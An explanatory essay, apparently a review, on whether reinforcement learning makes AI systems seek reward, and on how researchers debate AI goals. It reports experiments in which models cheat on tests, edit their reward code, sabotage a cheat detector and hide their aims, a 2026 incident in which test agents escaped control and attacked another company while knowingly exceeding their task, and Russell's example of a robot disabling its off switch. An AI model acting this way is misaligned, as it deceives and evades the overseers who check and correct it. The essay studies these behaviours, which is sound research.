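Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of RL, attacked the idea of reward as a goal in the same year. He argued that people had misread what reward does in the most common training methods. The simplest method that adjusts a policy directly changes each of its parameters, θ, by this rule:

θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in θ that would make the action more likely. G is the total reward that followed, and α is again the step size. Suppose an agent at a fork goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise goes right. The single parameter θ starts at 0, so the two directions are equally likely. The agent goes left and gets a reward of 1. With α = 0.5, θ rises to 0.25, and the probability of going left rises from 50% to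 56%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 62%.

None of this requires the agent to know about the reward. The reward is a multiplier in a calculation done by a separate program, and its only lasting effect on the agent is a stronger tendency to go left. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a more elaborate rule of the same family, which replaces G with the comparison between attempts.

Turner concluded that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish it has noticed becomes more inclined to notice rubbish and pick it up. If thoughts about the reward button didn't contribute to the action, the reward doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. A robot that cares about tidiness would therefore leave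 the button alone, like the people who refuse an addictive drug in Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton.

Selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce an AI that wants reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the exit in the corridor. Human evolution, which Cotra also mentions, is a good example of how far the result can be from what was selected for.

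Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly. It applies much less well to a system that predicts the reward of several plans and picks the plan with the highest, and it doesn't apply to AIXI, which is defined to maximise reward. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms have reward as their target and which don't. It reports that gwern, who wrote the essay on tool AIs mentioned earlier, had told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

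Language models raise a different difficulty, which Turner has since acknowledged. His robot begins training with no idea of reward, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about RL, including stories about machines that will do anything for reward. It may therefore think "This will get me a high score" from the start, and an update can strengthen that thought like any other. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary RL to make it a system's main motive. He expects models to cheat in ways that resemble the cheating that training happened to reward, without caring much about the reward signal itself.

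### Choosing a character

Turner's concession suggests that what a model wants may depend heavily on what it read before RL began. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a network has to represent what each of them knows and intends. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly deal with.

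Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the general idea to several earlier writers. Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In its strictest form, the update follows Bayes's rule:

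P(character | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | character) × P(character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being a careful helper and 5% to it being a saboteur. Training then rewards the model for writing code with a security flaw.

| Situation | Chance that a helper writes it | Chance that a saboteur writes it | Probability of saboteur afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
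| Nobody asked for a flaw | 1% | 50% | 72% |
| The user asked for a flaw | 90% | 90% | 5% |

The reward and the code are the same in both rows, but only the first row makes the Assistant look malicious. Jan Betley and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. When they trained models to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't asked for, the models began to express a wish to harm people or rule the world. This broader change didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training is now called inoculation prompting.

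Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious in this way, researchers found a pattern of activity that controlled much of the bad behaviour. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. In another study, the finished assistant behaved worse when researchers added more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text, and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved ones.

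A model might then seek reward because it is playing the role of an AI that seeks reward. When the Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, it filled in making paperclips. Its later training probably didn't reward making paperclips, but that goal is common in stories about dangerous AI.

It isn't clear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is probably too strong, and note that AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal without any human characters to draw on. They also describe an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the words of a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model liked and one it disliked. In one version, the model completed the sentence with the outcome it preferred 88% of the time and with the other 1% of the time, whereas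 the base model usually rated both outcomes about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

More RL could weaken the character further. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the longer article, *The persona selection model*, pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which RL uses more computing power than pretraining and distorts the existing persona. Marks and colleagues agree that this could happen. They say they didn't notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly increased RL, but they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

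### Where the predictions differ

All three accounts lead us to expect some reward hacking, so finding more of it does little to decide between them. They differ more clearly in other situations:

| Situation | If the model aims at reward | If reward has built habits | If training has chosen a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can have the score or finish the task, but not both | It takes the score | It does whatever resembles its training | It depends on whether the character is a cheat |
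| Training rewards the same cheating with and without permission | It behaves the same elsewhere | It may behave differently, if permission changed the thinking that led to the cheating | It becomes worse elsewhere only if it cheated without permission |
| It can edit its own reward | It does so if it expects to get away with it | It usually leaves the reward alone | It does what that character would do |

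The habits column is the vaguest because Turner's account describes how motives form but not which ones will form. To predict what a model will do, we would have to know which computations it was running when it was rewarded.

### Cheating on tests

In June 2025 METR reported that recent models were cheating in its tests, often in sophisticated ways. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought this might be because o3 had access to the scoring code in the research tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user would want this kind of cheating, and the answer was no every time.

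That last result is a small, real example of Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. It suggests that misunderstanding the task isn't the only reason models cheat. It doesn't show that o3 wanted a high score, since a habit of making the tests pass by any available means would produce the same behaviour and the same honest answer afterwards.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught a pretrained model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either extra documents or its instructions. They then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to these cheats. One cheat was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed.

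The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests unrelated to programming scores. It cooperated with imaginary criminals, and in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer practical tasks.

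They then changed the instructions to present cheating as acceptable during training. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

This is the best evidence so far for the character view. Both versions of the model got their rewards in the same way and at nearly the same rate, so a difference in reward can't explain why one turned out so much worse. A simple reward-seeker has nothing to gain by helping criminals, but it would have a reason to sabotage a program that detects cheating, so Cotra's account fits that one result well. Turner can say that permission changed which thoughts came before the cheating, and therefore which thoughts the reward strengthened. This is sensible, but he would have struggled to predict the size of the effect.

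The study is weaker evidence of how often this happens by accident, because MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats would work. Marks and colleagues also published their article three months after the study, although the article's ideas are several years older.

### Tests of the motive itself

Some experiments come closer to offering the model reward and watching what it does. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. The model edited that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 attempts, while a model without this training never did in 100,000.

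Turner counts the low rate as a success for his view, and it suggests that a model can learn to cheat without becoming strongly interested in its reward. But the rate rose from zero even though the researchers had never trained the model to edit its reward. Cotra could reply that the rate was low because the model was too weak to notice that it could edit its reward, or too cautious to try.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with the words a grader was looking for. Given a choice of graders, the trained models preferred the less knowledgeable one. When they could write their own reward function, they tended to write one that gave them a high reward.

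This looks very much like reward-seeking, but the models learned it only by imitating text, not from reward. A model can therefore act like a reward-seeker because its training examples came from such a character, and an observer who saw only the finished model might wrongly attribute the behavior to RL. The experiment doesn't rule out that RL can also produce this motive.

Turner has proposed a stricter standard. He would accept that a system had become a reward-seeker if it chose a higher reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. The system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, not just exploit a loophole in the task, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary RL, without instructions or examples that encouraged it. The standard is useful because someone could meet it, but it is demanding, since an AI that sought reward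 in half of such cases would fail the test and still be dangerous.

### The agents that wanted to know about the scorer

The largest body of evidence from 2026 comes from an accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR researchers, one of them Cotra, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked.

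Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had found an illegitimate way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check.

The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

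| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Resources that might be useful to all the agents | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 cheated mostly where it could see the scoring code, whereas these agents went looking for information about a scorer they couldn't see. The models and tests were different, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend, but the difference fits Cotra's argument and is hard to explain as a narrow habit of exploiting loopholes.

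Other findings fit Cotra's picture less well. Some agents ran experiments to help others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of a passing score. Some of these agents thought they had already failed and so had little to lose, but one volunteer still had a very large budget left. The investigators also saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, which is what an agent that wanted only its own reward should have done. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the sacrifices may have been a trained habit applied too broadly.

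The agents also showed little interest in deceiving people. They often planned how to fool the automated scorer, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and they wrote down their intentions openly. A model playing Cotra's training game should care a great deal about what its overseers see. These agents may have ignored people because they believed that only the scorer decided their result. Either way, the evidence supports a desire for a passing score on the task at hand much better than it supports a long-term plan to control reward.

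Marks and colleagues would find the agents' tone as interesting as their aims. The agents expressed delight at discovering one another and discussed fairness, and one argued itself into a sacrifice after what it called an "emotional check". They also knew that they were going beyond what they had been asked to do. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a proposal that involved manipulating a real person, but such objections rarely stopped the agents. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The character view can explain this recognisably human excuse after the fact more easily than it could have predicted it, since most of the helpful characters in the pretraining text would have given up on the task and said so.

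All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their actions, as the puzzle experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest. The investigators also didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they warn that the model they used for the analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. They didn't investigate how the motives arose in training, so the report can't show whether reward created the agents' interest in the scorer or strengthened something they had learned from text.

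### Results that would count against each view

Cotra's view would be seriously weakened if very capable models went on finishing their tasks honestly when cheating would earn more reward and they had good reason to think nobody would find out. But as she says, a model playing the training game would also behave well in any test it recognised. Researchers who stop finding bad behaviour may have removed it, or they may have taught the model to recognise tests. Optimists and pessimists could therefore go on citing the same results for years. Experiments like MacDiarmid's avoid part of this problem because they compare two models with the same rewards and don't depend on catching a model that is good at hiding its bad behaviour.

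A system that met Turner's 70% standard would refute his prediction, though not his point that reward works by strengthening what is already there. His account would be more informative if someone could forecast what a model would later want by measuring its thinking early in RL.

The character view is hard to disprove at present, because human writing contains saints, swindlers and machines obsessed with reward, so almost any motive matches some character. To make the view testable, its defenders have to say in advance which character a given kind of training will bring out, as they can with inoculation prompting. Another test would be to pretrain a model on text with everything about AI and reward removed, then train it with ordinary RL. If the model still came to seek reward, it couldn't have copied the motive from stories about machines.

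## Attempts to settle the disagreement by discussion

People who disagree about what goals AI will have can also try to resolve the disagreement through discussion. Three attempts are well documented: a thread of Facebook comments, a series of long typed conversations, and an eight-week study that measured participants' beliefs before and after.

### Coffee and the off switch

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, objected in the comments when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, informally chaired the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

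Russell asked his opponents to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of interfering:

| Version of the problem | Robot leaves the person alone | Robot presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's | 0.99 | 1 |
| Pressing brings a 2% chance that others stop the robot | 0.99 | 0.98 |
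| The designer adds a penalty of 10 for pressing | 0.99 | −9 |

Russell, Zador and LeCun were all correct, but about different problems. In Russell's version, the best policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. Zador replied that a robot that isn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people. LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would leave out the penalty.

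But the penalty covers only one button. If the robot could lock the person out of the kitchen without a penalty, its expected reward would again be 1. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many such cases for anyone to list. Russell concluded that engineers should stop giving machines a fixed objective and instead build machines that are unsure what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

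LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it showed that companies correct their mistakes.

LeCun and Russell had different machines in mind. LeCun thinks of an AI as something engineers assemble, with an objective they can inspect and change and only the drives they put in. He pointed out that orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, don't try to dominate. Russell thinks of intelligence as skill at achieving an objective, so if engineers improve the skill and leave the objective slightly wrong, the error does more damage. This model lets him predict trouble without knowing how the future machine will work. LeCun didn't want to argue about autonomous machines until somebody had at least the beginning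 of a design for one.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* finds that the participants didn't significantly change their minds, and warns that the thread could confuse newcomers. But the subject of the argument did change. LeCun started by denying that intelligence brings a drive for power. Near the end, he said he thought both sides accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update an AI's objectives and correct them when harm appears. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of someone accidentally building a very powerful system whose bad objective nobody could change. Bengio replied that a more powerful system would find gaps in its objective more easily and do more damage through them, which would leave less time for corrections. Whether people could make those corrections in time is a much better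 question than whether robots have instincts, but the thread ended there.

### Deep and shallow problem-solving

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of conversations on a chat server that MIRI had set up for the purpose. They typed for hours, and other researchers added comments. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is extremely difficult. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised his argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), and it goes roughly as follows:

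1. Companies will go on making AI more capable until a careless one destroys the world or someone uses an AI to prevent this.
2. Either outcome requires plans that work in the real world in spite of obstacles.
3. The simplest way to produce such plans is to predict the consequences of many possible actions and search for those that lead to the desired result. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism.
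4. Training selects systems for impressive results. It will therefore produce consequentialist reasoning sooner or later, but it does little to fix what the reasoning aims at.
5. Most aims give a system reasons to survive and gain power, so the default outcome is a catastrophe.

Ngo suggested using AIs that help with alignment research but aren't capable enough to take over, or building an AI that describes plans but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that an AI good enough at alignment research to make a difference would already be dangerous, and that much of the danger is in the plan itself. If engineers understand 9,900 steps of a 10,000-step plan and take the other hundred on trust, those hundred could do the damage even if the AI never acts.

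Their first conversation began with the difference between deep and shallow patterns of problem-solving. Yudkowsky believes that hard problems require a deep, general skill at finding routes to an outcome, and that this skill is dangerous wherever it appears. Ngo expects shallower skills to be enough for more of these problems. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which he wrote afterwards, starts from the observation that AIs solved challenges such as chess while being much less general than people had thought necessary. Language models have since made this evidence less clear, because the systems that do well at mathematics are also fairly general.

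Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on RL in particular, because it covers any training that selects strongly for results.

In a later conversation, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had made related mistakes about consequentialism and about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. He thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on a powerful abstraction in both cases, and asked what the theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky compared it to thermodynamics, which lets us reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. But physicists trust thermodynamics because it has made many precise predictions that turned out to be right, and Ngo was asking for similar predictions.

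Neither man gave up his main position, though each could now say more exactly where he thought the other went wrong. The conversations led to a long series of follow-ups. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), still opens with summaries of the original debate and comments on them.

### Eight weeks of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a more controlled attempt in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The participants read background material, argued online and had regular video calls with someone from the other side. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that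 would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
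| By 2100, AI exceeds people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' estimates still didn't overlap at the end. The highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%. Six people in the worried group had lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the political response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

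Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well, because each side could restate the other's main arguments fairly accurately. The groups also largely agree about whether highly capable AI will arrive this century. The sceptics expect it to remain more like a tool than an agent, to gain physical skills slowly, and to leave a long tail of tasks that need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Two of them thought AI would gain little more from reading text but said they would reconsider if it could learn from sensory data as people do, which is close to LeCun's view. The worried group sees intelligence as a general source of power, and points out that the arrival of humans wiped out many large mammals. They also find arguments like Omohundro's about survival and resources convincing.

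The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether the worried group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, since the latter could be special pleading. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Both points seem fair, but the study covered only one topic, so it can't separate the two explanations.

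The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, the answer should close the gap by only about 5%. Take a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%, who make up the typical pair for this question:

| Finding by 2030 | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap in percentage points |
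|---|---|---|---|
| AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| AI has not been shown to have them | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 |

If the dangerous abilities appear, these two people will disagree more than they do now. The question brings their views closer only because both think the reassuring answer is more likely.

The answer to another question would be expected to push the groups apart. The question is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will have halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The answer would greatly affect the worried group's estimates, but most of the sceptics who considered it wouldn't change theirs at all. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

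### Banning the contested word

Some of this disagreement is about words. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to find out how much. The two sides stop using the contested word, then look for a part of the original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If no such part exists, the dispute was only verbal, but if they find one, they can argue about that instead.

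LeCun and Russell's disagreement might have been clearer if they had avoided the term "self-preservation instinct". LeCun wrote that a coffee-fetching robot's instinct would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, which implies that the robot would protect itself until then, as Russell also says. They agree about what that robot would do and disagree about whether real designers would include safeguards that work.

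The sentence "RL can produce general intelligence" contains at least three contested expressions: "RL", "can" and "general intelligence". Much of the Loosemore thread turned on the first of these. Without them, the sentence could mean any of the following:

| What someone might mean | A typical supporter | A typical critic |
|---|---|---|
| With unlimited computing power and sensible starting beliefs, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score would do well at almost any task | Agrees | Agrees |
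| A network that learns to predict human text, and then practises tasks for marks, can do much of the work that people do on computers | Agrees | Agrees |
| A network that starts with random settings and never sees human data could reach the same level on computers that a company can afford | Agrees | Disagrees |

Two people can argue at length about the original sentence with only the first two claims in mind, even though they would have nothing to disagree about. Unlike those claims, the third could be tested by building the network.

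The test has limits. The replacements contain words like "sensible" and "level", which people can also dispute, and Chalmers accepts that some words may be too basic to replace. A verbal dispute can still matter in practice, since investors may care whether a success counts as a success for RL. But more experiments won't help the two sides settle an argument about credit.

### The same success, opposite conclusions

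Other disagreements survive even when everyone uses words the same way. Psychologists have often treated it as a sign of bias when two people see the same evidence and their beliefs move further apart. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that this can also happen to people who reason perfectly by Bayes's rule. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, their beliefs must move in the same direction. But their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else that they disagree about.

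Suppose Asha and Tom each give a 50% probability to the claim that RL suffices for general intelligence. They then read about a language model that became very good at mathematics after training with rewards. Asha gives such a success a probability of 0.8 if RL suffices and 0.4 if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, her new probability is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

Tom thinks the success came mainly from hidden ingredients, such as the human text the model had learned from. If RL sufficed, he would expect companies to be dropping these ingredients by now, so a success that relies on them is a little more likely if RL doesn't suffice. He gives it a probability of 0.5 if RL suffices and 0.7 if it doesn't:

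(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.42

Asha moves up to 67% and Tom moves down to 42%, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. More news of this sort widens their disagreement. If they see four more independent successes of the same kind and read them the same way, Asha reaches 97% and Tom falls to 16%.

Something similar happened in the forecasting study when Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would have raised their estimates, eight would have lowered them, and four wouldn't have changed them. The study's two groups were each divided on this. Some participants thought such growth would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

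Bayes's rule doesn't excuse every reading of the evidence, though. If the success lowers Tom's probability, its absence has to raise it:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.625

This makes sense if Tom thought companies might succeed without human text. But if he would also have treated a failed model as further proof that RL isn't enough, he is counting both results in his favour. Asha should likewise ask whether a failure would have lowered her estimate to 25%, as her own numbers imply. We can find out only if they write their numbers down before they see the result.

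### Practices that helped

The most useful practice is to agree in advance on predictions that differ. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration, in which opponents identify exactly where they disagree, decide together what evidence would settle it, collect that evidence and publish the result whoever turns out to be right. This doesn't often convert either side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group said they had learned when each theory holds, which is a useful result.

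Predictions can also provide some evidence for one side before the main question is settled. In a 2022 tournament that preceded the forecasting study, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters a little less about the speed of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction.

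Both sides also need to trust whoever or whatever settles a question. A question about what alignment researchers will think in 2030 can't bring them together if only one side trusts those researchers, but both can check whether a program solved a set of problems. Good questions are also hard to invent. To help find them, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in *Conditional Trees* in which experts map how the answer to one question would change their forecasts on others.

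Some simple habits helped the conversations. Bengio restated both sides' arguments, and the thread became more precise afterwards. Ngo noticed that he had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so he wrote down his own for others to criticise. Yudkowsky asked people who summarised him to report what he had said on a particular occasion rather than guess at what he mainly believed.

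Asha and Tom could use these practices on the RL question. Suppose they agree on a test in which a company trains an agent without any human text, and independent examiners check whether it can learn university mathematics by a certain date. Both give the agent a 30% chance of passing if RL suffices and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If the agent passes, Asha moves from 67% to 97% and Tom from 42% to 91%, so they nearly agree. If it fails, they fall to 59% and 34% and remain 25 points apart, because both expected it to fail whether or not RL suffices. They would therefore also need an easier test, one that Asha would be surprised to see an agent fail.
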